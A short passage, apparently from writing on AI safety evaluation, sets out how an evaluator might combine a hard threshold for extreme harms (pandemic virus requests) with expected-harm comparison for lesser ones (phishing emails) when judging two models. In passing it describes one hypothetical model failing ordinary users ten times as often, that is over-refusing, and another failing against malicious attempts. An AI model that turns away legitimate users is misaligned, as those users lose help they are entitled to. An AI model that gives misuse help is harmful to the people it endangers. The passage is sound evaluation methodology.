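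An evaluator can first apply a threshold for extreme harms, then compare models by total expected harm for less extreme ones. If the 10,000 malicious attempts were requests for help making a pandemic virus, A's 50% failure rate would rule it out regardless of how rarely it failed ordinary users. B might pass, but its developer would still have to explain why it failed ordinary users ten times as often as A. If the attempts were requests for phishing emails, a strict threshold would make little sense, and the evaluator could compare A and B by expected harm, using a range of estimates for uncertain inputs.
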